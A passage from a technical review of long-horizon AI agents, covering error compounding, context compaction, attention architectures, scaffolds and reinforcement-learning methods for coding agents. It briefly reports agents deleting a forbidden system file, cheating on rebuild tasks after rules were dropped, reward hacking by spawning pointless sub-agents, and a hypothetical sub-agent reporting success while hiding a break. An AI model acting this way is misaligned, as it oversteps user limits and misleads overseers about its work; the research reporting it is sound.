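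The records of individual runs provide better evidence of recovery. Based on samples of failed runs, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes than earlier ones, which repeated actions that hadn't worked.

### When earlier steps make later ones harder

So far we have assumed that the chance of a mistake does not depend on what came before. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption by giving models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure is a failure of execution.

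Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best model tested without written-out reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation grew.

The decline could have come from the length of the conversation or from the model's own mistakes, which accumulate as the conversation gets longer. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, some correct and some wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models were less accurate than at the start even when the history was fully correct, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Very large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, were almost perfect after a correct history. But all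 of the models made more errors as the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from pre-training, because the most likely continuation of a series of wrong answers is another wrong answer.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be an effect of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results over continuing the text. The scaffold also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so less earlier text could influence the next answer.

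Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models could add at most about six numbers at once with 80% accuracy. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5 therefore made about one error per 10,000 steps, assuming its errors were independent. Yet it failed at about half of METR's tasks that take a person three and a half hours. Such a task is unlikely to need thousands of simple look-ups, so errors of this kind probably explain few of its failures.

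Other kinds of interference persist even when a model reasons. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, a chain of small calculations. At each step the model multiplied the previous result by a number from one list and added a number from another. The 24-step version of each problem was the first half of the 48-step version. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when they were the first half of the longer one.

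In a repeat of the experiment, most of the extra failures came close to where the shorter task ended. Of the runs in which the model got the first 18 steps right, 1.8% of the short ones and 13.4% of the long ones failed in steps 19 to 24. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for most of the effect, though they added only 144 tokens, a tiny fraction of a modern context window. When Zhao supplied the correct halfway result and set steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, the model failed about as often as on a short task, so the second half was no harder in itself.

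The effect was bigger in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, which got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the task had 96 steps. Both are small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in a large coding agent. But these results show that a long task isn't always equivalent to a short one followed by another.

### Lengthening real tasks

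*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* tests agents on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. The researchers lengthened tasks that agents could already do, either by adding necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both well behind the best models of late 2026.

Success rates held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. For web agents, the drop came when tasks became only slightly longer, while agents working with databases and operating systems handled longer tasks before it came. With the robot arms, the GPT-5 agent's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three. If each level had added one equally difficult subtask and errors were independent, the rate would have fallen only to 86%, 79% and 74%.

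This evidence that long tasks bring new difficulties is weaker than it looks. The robot experiment had the unusual restriction that the model had to write out the complete plan before the robot moved, so it never got a chance to see a dropped cube and pick it up again. Joined tasks can also be harder than their parts for reasons unrelated to length, for example because the same arm has to put down one cube before it can take another. For the web and operating-system tasks, the researchers kept only those that GPT-5-mini had solved perfectly in a baseline run. Some of those successes may have been luck, in which case scores would have fallen in a second test even at the same length.

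In one trajectory, a web agent had to report the total of a cancelled order and then open the video games section. It found the total, $365.42, but decided to report it after visiting the other page. By then it acted as if it had never seen the number, and it went back and forth until it reached the 60-step limit. Another agent was told not to touch sensitive system files but later deleted one, even though the instruction was still in its context window.

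A language model sorted the failures into seven types. Mistakes that arise during the run, such as bad plans and accumulated errors, made up 72.5% of failures, and the rest involved memory problems, forgotten instructions or false assumptions. The model's labels agreed well with one person's on a sample of 40 runs. But the labels only describe what a failed run looked like, and a bad plan may be the result of an earlier mistake rather than the original cause of the failure.

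### Comparing a long task with its parts

To measure how much length itself contributes to failure, we need to know how well the agent does on each part separately. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that completes each of four repairs 80% of the time when it does them separately. If errors were independent, it would complete all four 41% of the time. If it actually does so only 10% of the time, ordinary compounding can't explain the roughly fourfold gap.

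They call the natural logarithm of that factor the horizon residual, which is 1.41 here. Because it is a logarithm, the contributions of the four repairs add up to the total. If the third repair accounts for 0.6 of the 1.41, a developer should look there first, though the damage may have happened earlier. The residual can be negative if the agent does better on the whole task than on its parts, for instance because an early repair teaches it something that helps with a later one.

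The comparison is easy to get wrong. Starting an agent on each part separately can show it how to divide the task, which it would otherwise have to work out itself, and may also give it more total time. Both would make the prediction too optimistic and the residual too large. Peng and colleagues found no published study that carried out the full comparison with suitable controls, but a few come close.

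ChainSWE is a benchmark of 304 software bugs arranged in 100 chains, in which each repair builds on the last. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they began each one with a correct version of the code, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. Those changes had made the later bugs harder to fix. The bugs were the same in both cases, so the difference can't be explained by more difficult bugs or by the need to get several right in a row.

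Agents failed 663 times on later bugs in the chains. In 318 of these failures (48%), the same system had fixed the bug when it started from correct code. Some of these may be due to chance, since an agent can fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. The other 52% were on bugs that the systems also failed to fix from correct code, so damage from earlier changes isn't needed to explain them.

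On SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of larger software changes, agents scored roughly 80% or more when each change started from a clean copy of the code, but the best score was 38% when they had to build on their own work. Part of that drop may be the ordinary compounding of failure rates over successive changes, but nobody has multiplied the separate scores along each chain of changes to check how much this explains.

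Accumulated reliability probably explains most of the growth in task length so far. In Hamilton's analysis, better models had lower failure rates overall, but κ showed no clear relationship with capability, as expected if progress came mainly from making fewer mistakes, or repairing more of them, on tasks of every length. Accumulated reliability explains less of the remaining failures. When agents in ChainSWE had to work on top of their own changes, they lost 38% of the fixes they could make when starting from correct code. A test of separate short tasks would have missed this loss.

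## What do the model's architecture and the surrounding software contribute?

When the history of a long task no longer fits in the context window, the scaffold has to shorten it or end the run. If the scaffold shortens the history, how well the agent continues depends on what is kept and whether the rest is stored elsewhere.

### Summarising and continuing

The simplest way to make room in the context window is to delete the oldest messages or tool results. *Slipstream* (2026) calls such rules brittle, because a detail that seems incidental may become necessary later. For example, an early test result may look obsolete, but the agent may later need it to tell whether a fault existed before its own changes.

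Most scaffolds, including Codex, now use compaction instead. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes a version in which the model summarises its own history and continues from the summary and the last few messages. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out that this text becomes the agent's only record of its history, and that the model writes the next summary from it.

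In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents lose this way. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts and interrupted a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of twelve models then compressed the history to a tenth of its length, and the agent continued from there. The agent finished only 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

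For web searches, success fell from 52.9% after an early interruption to 34.6% after a late one. For coding, it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. A coding agent's progress is in its files, while a search agent's findings are only in the conversation. Coding agents given only the half-changed files, with no history, finished 66.7% of the tasks after an early interruption, slightly more than the 64.0% with a summary. After a late one they finished 71.9%, well below the 86.1% with a summary, so the files don't hold everything an agent needs.

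When a summary left out something important, agents repeated finished work more often, and many used up their remaining actions. When a summary presented a guess as a fact, agents were more likely to stop early.

This test is harsher than normal use. The coding runs averaged under 9,000 tokens, so a tenth of the history was only a few hundred tokens. The agent was also allowed no more actions than the original run had needed, so it failed if it needed even one more.

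In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used runs long enough to fill a context window. Their agents spent hours replicating research papers, rebuilding programs or training small models, and the scaffold compacted the context at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. The threshold made no measurable difference to the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on paper replication at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. The study had only a few tasks per benchmark and two runs of each, so it could easily have missed modest losses.

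Which model writes the summary can matter more. When the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote it, GPT-5.4's score on paper replication fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Opus 4.6's score stayed about the same.

Compaction also removed things that the scores didn't measure. The program-rebuilding tasks came with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. The first summary left out about one of the three on average, and the tenth left out about two. Once a rule is gone, nothing brings it back. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the features users had asked for, but 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can rediscover a half-built feature in the code, but "don't touch the tax module" may exist only in the conversation. (Lost rules didn't start the cheating in these tests, which began before the first compaction.)

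A faulty compaction step can harm a run without stopping it. *T1* (2026) reports a training campaign in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because of a mismatched length setting. The scaffold used a short fragment of the history instead. Agents then repeated completed work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

### Notes, files and retrieval

Some of these losses are easy to prevent. A scaffold can keep the original instructions outside the part it compresses, as Chen and colleagues did, and the agent can keep its plan and decisions in files, as Codex did in its 25-hour build. But the notes can be incomplete, because the agent selects what to record, and they go out of date if it changes the code without updating them.

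Saving the full history avoids that choice. Salle and colleagues wrote it to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. No model did measurably better than with a summary alone, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on paper replication fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. One likely reason is that an agent has to detect that something is missing before it searches the file, and whatever it retrieves takes up space in the context window again.

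Another method removes old tool results but keeps a record of each call, so the agent can often run the call again. It did about as well on paper replication as summarising alone. It works badly if the result can't be reproduced, for example because a web page has changed.

### Why long contexts are costly

A larger window postpones these problems, but it takes a lot of memory. In a standard attention layer, the model computes a "key" and a "value" for every token, each a list of numbers. To produce the next token, it compares a "query" with all the earlier keys and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match it more closely. The caching described earlier avoids recomputing the keys and values, but the model still has to store them all and read them again for each new token.

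Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026 with a million-token window, uses this full attention in only 24 of its 93 layers. The blogger codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, works out the saving. K3's full-attention layers store keys and values in a compressed form of 576 numbers per token. At two bytes each, that is 1,152 bytes per layer, so a million tokens need:

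| Design | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention in all 93 layers | 93 × 1,152 bytes × 1,000,000 | 107 GB |
| Full attention in 24 layers | 24 × 1,152 bytes × 1,000,000, plus 0.23 GB for the other 69 | 28 GB |

This is the memory for a single conversation, in addition to the memory for the model's weights. Without the compression, each layer would need 49,152 bytes per token, and 93 layers would need about 4.6 terabytes. For conversations shorter than about 2,900 tokens, the mixed design uses more memory than full attention would, because it needs the 0.23 GB regardless of length.

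The other 69 layers use linear attention, which weights each value by the plain product of query and key. This lets the model rearrange the sum:

Σ (q·kᵢ) vᵢ = qᵀ (Σ kᵢvᵢᵀ) = qᵀS

The matrix S doesn't depend on the query, so the model can add each token to it and then discard that token's key and value. Each of the 96 parallel "heads" in a K3 layer has one such matrix, which stays at 128 by 128 numbers however long the text is.

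In exchange, the model loses exact recall. Suppose it has stored the value 1 under each of two keys whose dot product is 0.5. Looking up the first key returns 1.5 instead of 1, because half of the second value is added to the first. At most 128 keys of this size can avoid overlapping, and a long run has far more tokens than that.

K3's version, Kimi Delta Attention, limits the interference by updating the matrix at every token:

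Sₜ = (I − βkkᵀ) Diag(α) Sₜ₋₁ + βkvᵀ

Here α makes each of the 128 rows decay at its own rate, the bracket removes a share β of what the matrix currently returns for this key, and the last term writes the new value. If β is 1 and a variable changes from 30 to 31, the model replaces the old value instead of adding to it. A matrix of fixed size still can't reliably return an exact token from far back, such as an error code from the second hour, so K3 keeps full attention in every fourth layer and in the last one.

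The mixture also complicates caching, which matters for agents because they resend their history at every step. *Kimi K3*, from the developers of the model-serving software SGLang, explains that stored keys and values never change, so several requests can share them, whereas the linear layers overwrite their matrix at every token. SGLang therefore saves read-only copies of the matrix at certain points and gives each request its own copy to change.

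A million-token window doesn't necessarily beat compaction. Moonshot's Kimi team (2026) tested its K3 model on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches. K3 scored 90.4% with the full window and no compaction, and 91.2% when the scaffold compacted at 300,000 tokens.

### Dividing the work among agents

A scaffold can also give parts of a task to other agents, each with its own context window. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's report on an earlier model, describes Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator agent decides what to delegate and creates sub-agents to work in parallel. The sub-agents return their results without the full record of their work, so the orchestrator's window fills much more slowly.

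Moonshot trained the orchestrator with reinforcement learning and left the sub-agents unchanged, because it is hard to tell from a final result which agent deserves the credit. The reward had three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first part rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because it otherwise tended to do everything itself. But an orchestrator could collect that reward by launching many pointless sub-agents, so the middle part rewards only subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The last part scores the final result. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only the final result was rewarded.

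Moonshot also limited the number of "critical steps", a measure that counts only the longest branch of parallel work. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three sub-agents that need 20, 25 and 60 steps, the total is 61. Adding a fourth short branch doesn't change the total, but splitting the longest branch into two parallel branches of 30 steps cuts it to 31.

In Moonshot's tests, the swarm did better than a single K2.5 agent on all three benchmarks:

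| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached the same quality 3 to 4.5 times faster. On BrowseComp, a single agent that discarded its accumulated history when it grew too long scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm, so most of the swarm's 17.8-point gain there is not due to working in parallel. Moonshot designed its own benchmark to reward dividing the work. Critical steps leave out most of the computation that parallel agents use, so the swarm may also have cost much more to run.

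All these tasks involve searching, reading or writing in bulk, which is easy to divide. The billing job would be less suited to sub-agents, because one could correct the date function and report success without mentioning that the discount module relied on the old behaviour. The orchestrator would then have no record that revealed the problem.

### Does the model or the scaffold matter more?

Scaffolds differ in many ways besides how they handle a full context window. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of scaffold source code, found that Aider offers the model no tools to call, while SWE-agent offers 35. In some scaffolds the model decides what to do next, and in others the software or the user does.

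*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, using public leaderboards. It treats an agent's ability as the sum of a model effect, a scaffold effect and an effect of the particular pairing. Across 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the model appeared to account for 53% of the variation in ability and the scaffold for 38%. But most of the models had run in only one scaffold, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped, the model's share was 81%, the scaffold's 14% and the pairing's 5%, though the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

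Firmer evidence comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks on which many models ran in several scaffolds. The model accounts for 88% of the variation in scores, the scaffold for 8% and the pairing of the two for 4%. These shares depend on which entries are on the leaderboard. If it includes weak models, the choice of model looks more important than it would to someone choosing between the best two.

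In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on the same 642 coding tasks. The number in parentheses is how many of the 51 hardest tasks each combination solved.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

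The scaffold hardly changed the two stronger models' scores, though scores this close to 100% leave little room for differences. For Inkling, it changed the number of hard tasks solved by 11. Changing the model had a bigger effect. Within mini-swe-agent, Kimi K3 solved 45 of the hard tasks and Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 27. The scaffold affected token use more than it affected scores. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

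*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) found similar results on 65 tasks in making software faster. Averaged over three scaffolds, GLM beat DeepSeek by 12.7 points, but no difference between scaffolds was statistically significant.

However, some models perform much worse in one scaffold than in another. On one measure in *ANCHOR* (2026), a test of how coding agents handle constraints, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 10.5 points higher in Cline than in OpenCode. A developer who chose between these scaffolds by testing them with one of the models would have picked the lower-scoring one for the other model.

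Training can tie a model to a scaffold. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested models that their developers had fine-tuned on runs in SWE-agent. They beat the original model inside that scaffold, but the larger one didn't beat it outside. The smaller one, with 7 billion parameters, scored 24.5% inside and 5.9% outside. But the larger one scored 66.6% outside and 39.6% inside with a limit of ten steps, so training in a scaffold doesn't guarantee that a model does best there.

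Kimi K3 depends more on whether its scaffold sends back all of its earlier reasoning than on which scaffold it runs in. The Kimi team warns that the model's output may become highly unstable if any of that reasoning is missing, because Moonshot trained it with the reasoning in its context. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, it scored about the same in two scaffolds, with 67.5% in Moonshot's own Kimi Code and 67.3% in mini-swe-agent.

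The model therefore matters more than the scaffold on most of these tests, as long as the two are compatible. These tests are weaker evidence about very long tasks. The SWE-bench runs that Chen and colleagues collected averaged 8.8K tokens, so the scaffold would rarely have had to manage a full context window. On BrowseComp, where it does have to, better context management raised K2.5's score by 14.3 points but K3's by only 0.8. K3 has a window about four times as large and had less room to improve, so we can't tell how much of the scaffold's work a better model now does itself.

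### How quickly others can copy these techniques

Developers can copy compaction and note-keeping almost as soon as they read about them, because these need only changes to the scaffold. In February 2026, Moonshot used a history-discarding method with K2.5 that it had taken from a report DeepSeek published two months earlier. For K3, it adopted a compaction strategy from Anthropic's published model descriptions. Salle and colleagues could build all five of their methods into OpenCode because its code is public.

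Training a model to write good summaries is harder to copy. *RECAP* (2026) explains that a reward for the final result gives little information about the quality of any one summary, since success also depends on many later actions.

A new attention design spreads more slowly, because a developer usually has to build it into a model before pre-training. Moonshot published Kimi Delta Attention in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang et al., 2025) in October 2025, along with code and a trained model. By April 2026, *FG²-GDN* (2026) was using Kimi Linear's ratio of three linear-attention layers to one full-attention layer in experiments with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Moonshot itself took about nine months to get from that paper to K3, which is 58 times as large as the first model. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found that the median share of full-attention layers in seven models from 2026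 was about a quarter, although some of their developers may have arrived at that ratio independently.

Parts of Agent Swarm are easy to copy. Anyone can download K2.5 or write software that launches sub-agents, and Moonshot has published the reward formula. But Moonshot describes the tasks it used to train the orchestrator only in outline, so another developer would have to create its own tasks and pay for the reinforcement learning.

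## How does post-training teach a model to work for hours?

A base model would almost never finish a long task, so rewarding it for success would teach it almost nothing. Developers therefore train models in stages. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* gives the usual order as pre-training, mid-training, supervised fine-tuning as a "warm start", and then heavy reinforcement learning. Some developers train several specialist models this way and then distill them into one.

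### From imitation to practice

In mid-training, the model still learns by predicting the next token, but from a narrower mix of text that includes code, bug reports and records of tool use. By the time the model has to carry out requests, it is already familiar with the material an agent works with.

*KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), by the KwaiKAT team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes the later stages of training for a coding model. The team trained five specialist models from its previous model, KAT-Coder-V1. The specialists covered changing existing software, building web pages, working at the command line, searching the web, and general skills such as mathematics and following instructions. Each went through its own supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

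For the software specialist, the fine-tuning data included more than two million examples built from real bug reports and their fixes. It also included trajectories in which an agent explored an unfamiliar code base for up to 150 turns. Fine-tuning on a trajectory makes the model more likely to write what the agent wrote at each step, given everything that came before. The tool results stay in the prompt, but developers usually exclude them from the training loss because the model has to learn to respond to them rather than produce them.

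Long trajectories often contain detours, so developers have to choose which parts the model should imitate. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to build machine-learning systems in runs of up to 12 hours and 3,000 steps. They fine-tuned it on 636 runs by stronger models. If a run got much worse after its best result, they cut everything after that result. They kept earlier mistakes that the stronger model had recovered from, as examples of how to recover.

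They tested the model after each stage on 22 past competitions from Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, and counted how often its result would have earned a medal:

| Stage | Runs that earned a medal |
|---|---|
| Original model | 37.9% |
| After fine-tuning on general coding and tool use | 47.0% |
| After fine-tuning on machine-learning and scientific runs | 62.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.7% |

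Fine-tuning produced about two thirds of the gain. The percentages are consistent with three runs of each competition, or 66 runs in all, so the gain from reinforcement learning is seven runs.

A model trained by imitation learns only from situations its teacher got into, so when it makes a mistake its teacher wouldn't have made, it has no example to follow. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, including the bad ones.

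Kuaishou's reinforcement learning used more than 100,000 training samples. The team first had a leading closed model attempt the tasks and removed those it solved easily. They then rewrote each remaining task in several ways, from detailed specifications to vague requests, and ran the tasks in several scaffolds so that the model being trained wouldn't depend on any one of them.

In the last stage, Kuaishou merged the five specialists into a single student model using on-policy distillation, because averaging their weights would have made the model forget much of what they had learned. The student attempts a task, and the specialist best at that kind of task calculates how likely it would have been to write each token the student wrote. Training moves the student towards the specialist's probabilities and also rewards it for completing the task. The student thus gets feedback on every token,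 in situations it reached itself. Kuaishou calls this fusion "lossless" in the report's introduction but later acknowledges a slight loss compared with the specialists. The merged model scored 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, close to the 80.8% of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Learning from a group of attempts

Much of this reinforcement learning is based on group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task n times, and a verifier gives each attempt a reward r, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

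Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Aᵢ is the "advantage" of attempt i. Training makes every token the model wrote in that attempt more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The size of the change depends on the size of Aᵢ.

Suppose a model attempts a task 16 times and succeeds once. The mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is 0.242. The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about +3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. The success therefore has as much weight as the 15 failures combined, even if it succeeded by luck.

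If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all 16 succeed. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, calculate the share of groups that contain both successes and failures as 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate:

| Success rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 28% |
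| 5% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 97% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% | 28% |

At a 1% success rate, the model learns from only about 15% of groups of 16 attempts. If each attempt takes three hours, each of the other groups wastes 48 hours of agent time. This is a good reason to do supervised fine-tuning first. If it raises the success rate to 10%, the share of useful groups rises to 81%. The last row shows why developers also need a supply of harder tasks, since a model stops learning from those it has mastered.

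### Restarting from the middle

Another way to get more successes is to reuse the good part of a failed attempt. If a model gets each half of a task right 10% of the time, it completes the whole task in 1% of attempts. But when it restarts from the end of a correct first half, it succeeds 10% of the time.

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes such restarts possible. It runs each attempt in its own virtual machine and, after every turn, saves the agent's conversation and any changes to the disk. If it restored only the conversation, the agent might rely on a package that it had installed in the failed attempt but that was missing from the new machine.

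In training, the model makes two attempts from the beginning and three restarts from each, for a group of eight. If both original attempts fail, the model also acts as a reviewer. It reads the test results, picks where to restart and writes the first action of each restart. A restart that succeeds gets an advantage of 1, and one that fails gets 0. The first success in each family, meaning an original attempt and its restarts, also earns credit for the steps it inherited. The reviewer's diagnosis is removed from the prompt when the model learns from these attempts, so the model has to learn to make the correction without it.

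The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B with SPROUT and with ordinary GRPO on the same tasks:

| | Before training | GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |
| Time per training step | – | 3.77 hours | 2.28 hours |

SPROUT beat GRPO by 13.9 points on average, but GRPO made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks. A better-tuned GRPO might have narrowed the gap. SPROUT improved on the untrained model by only 3.5 points on DeepSWE.

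Much of the benefit may also come from the reviewer's advice. In a separate test without training, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% of DeepSWE tasks on the first attempt and 85.8% with SPROUT's restarts. When it restarted without the suggested first action, it solved 49.6%. The advice draws on test results that an agent wouldn't normally see, so the 85.8% doesn't measure what the model can do unaided. This matters less for training, because a developer already has the tests.

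### Crediting individual steps

GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. In the billing job, an agent might repair the date function correctly but leave the discount module broken. The attempt would fail, and training would make the correct repair less likely, along with every other step. Over many attempts, these errors in assigning credit tend to cancel out, but a developer can run fewer attempts when each takes hours.

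Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, give credit for milestones that a program can detect during an attempt. One is finding the relevant files. A file counts as 0.2 when its path appears in search results and as 1 when the agent has read its contents, and N is the average over all relevant files. The other milestone is progress on the tests:

V = p − 0.1·[b > 0] − 0.5·b

Here p is the share of the initially failing tests that now pass, and b is the share of the initially passing tests that the agent has broken. The bracket equals 1 if the agent has broken any tests and 0 otherwise. The overall measure of progress is 0.05N + 0.2V, and the reward for each step is the change it causes in this measure.

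Suppose four tests fail at the start and 100 pass. An edit fixes two of the four but breaks one of the 100. V rises from 0 to 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.395, so the edit earns 0.2 × 0.395, or 0.079. If the next edit repairs the test that the first edit broke, V rises to 0.5 and the second edit earns 0.021. The penalty for breaking a test cancels the reward for repairing it, so an agent can't collect points by repeatedly breaking and repairing tests. Earlier steps also receive a share of an edit's reward, which shrinks by a tenth with each step back. The step just before the first edit gets 0.014 from it, since that step may have been the search that found the right line.

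SWE-MILE adds this credit to an advantage based on the final result. If every attempt in a group fails, the result-based part is zero, but the model can still learn from the milestones. To avoid delaying the agent, SWE-MILE repeats the agent's changes in a second copy of the environment and runs the tests there while the agent continues. This added only about two seconds to an average attempt.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average turns on Verified |
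|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.6% | 30.8% | 80 |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 33.9% | 114 |
| SWE-MILE without milestone credit | 59.4% | 34.7% | 116 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% | 82 |

Milestone credit added between four and five points on each benchmark and made the agent's runs about 30% shorter. Credit for tests mattered more than credit for files. But the model generated text for only about five and a half minutes per training attempt, so these results don't show that the method works for attempts lasting hours. The delay from running the tests would also be harder to hide if they took an hour.

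MLExpert (Du et al.) treats everything the model does between two experiment results as one "window" and gives each window a reward, so the model can learn from the first experiment while the run continues. The reward is −1 for an error that the model caused, −0.4 for a valid result without a medal, 1 for a bronze or silver medal and 2 for a gold. From the second valid result on, the reward also rises by 0.2 if the result is better than the one before and falls by 0.2 if it is worse.

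The fine-tuned model had a medal rate of 62.1%. Training it further with these windows raised the rate to 72.7%, while training the same model with GRPO lowered it to 56.1% and another method that used only the final reward lowered it to 60.6%. The model trained with the windows won medals in 11 more of the 66 runs than the one trained with GRPO. The method suits machine learning because every experiment returns a score, but a task such as designing a new evaluation has no such score along the way.

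### Slow attempts and outdated data

Attempts at the same task can take very different lengths of time. If 15 attempts take an hour each and the sixteenth takes five, a system that waits for all of them to finish could leave three quarters of its capacity idle.

Asynchronous training avoids the wait by letting some processors produce new attempts while others update the model. But a long attempt may then begin under one version of the model and end under another. To correct for this, training weights each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. If these are 30% and 20%, the token counts 1.5 times as much. Developers limit this weight so that a few tokens don't dominate the update.

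Small differences can also build up. If the two versions differ by 0.1% on every token, always in the same direction, their ratio is about 22,000 over 10,000 tokens but only 1.65 over a single turn of 500 tokens. KAT-Coder-V2's training uses a separate ratio for each turn, as a compromise between one per token and one for the whole attempt. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* also presents this as a way to assign credit more precisely. But in the formula as written, each turn's advantage still comes from the group comparison, which can't distinguish a good turn from a bad one.

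*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026), a project led by the data company Snowflake, argues that the training method and the computer system have to be designed together, because the system's speed determines how old the training data is. To test this, the team repeatedly trained a small Qwen model on 160 tasks it could sometimes solve. A sound training method should let the model master all 160 and keep solving them.

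Two public training recipes reached a success rate of about 70% and then became unstable, and one collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks. Part of the problem was that scaffolds often tolerate errors, so when a scaffold repaired a malformed tool call and the attempt succeeded, training rewarded the malformed call too. Giving no reward to attempts with invalid calls or no proper submission raised success to 74.5%, but training collapsed on the forty-second pass. Checking the model's raw output, before any software could repair it, prevented the collapse and kept success at around 80%.

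The remaining improvement came from fixing the training system. The processors that generated text and those that trained the model did their arithmetic slightly differently, so they calculated different probabilities for the same token. The software also kept stored keys and values from the old model after an update. It distributed work unevenly, with one processor handling 186 requests while others had eight. Sending new work to the least busy processor cut the attempts too old to use from 27 to 0.8 per update, and the time per update from 22 minutes to 11.6. With all the fixes, the success rate reached 95.8% after more than 200 passes.

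The same recipe raised the 4-billion-parameter model from 47.4% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, using an existing set of tasks and a single machine with eight processors. This strengthens the doubt about SPROUT's and MLExpert's comparisons, since an ordinary method can look bad because it was set up poorly.

Tests can also be faulty. Among 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual checks, Arctic-SWE's developers found 5,351 (30%) whose tests accepted a plausible but wrong solution. They strengthened most of these tests, then trained one model with the old versions and another with the new. The model trained with the stricter tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 updates, while the other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 updates. During training, the model with the stricter tests had appeared to be doing worse because it no longer got credit for wrong answers.

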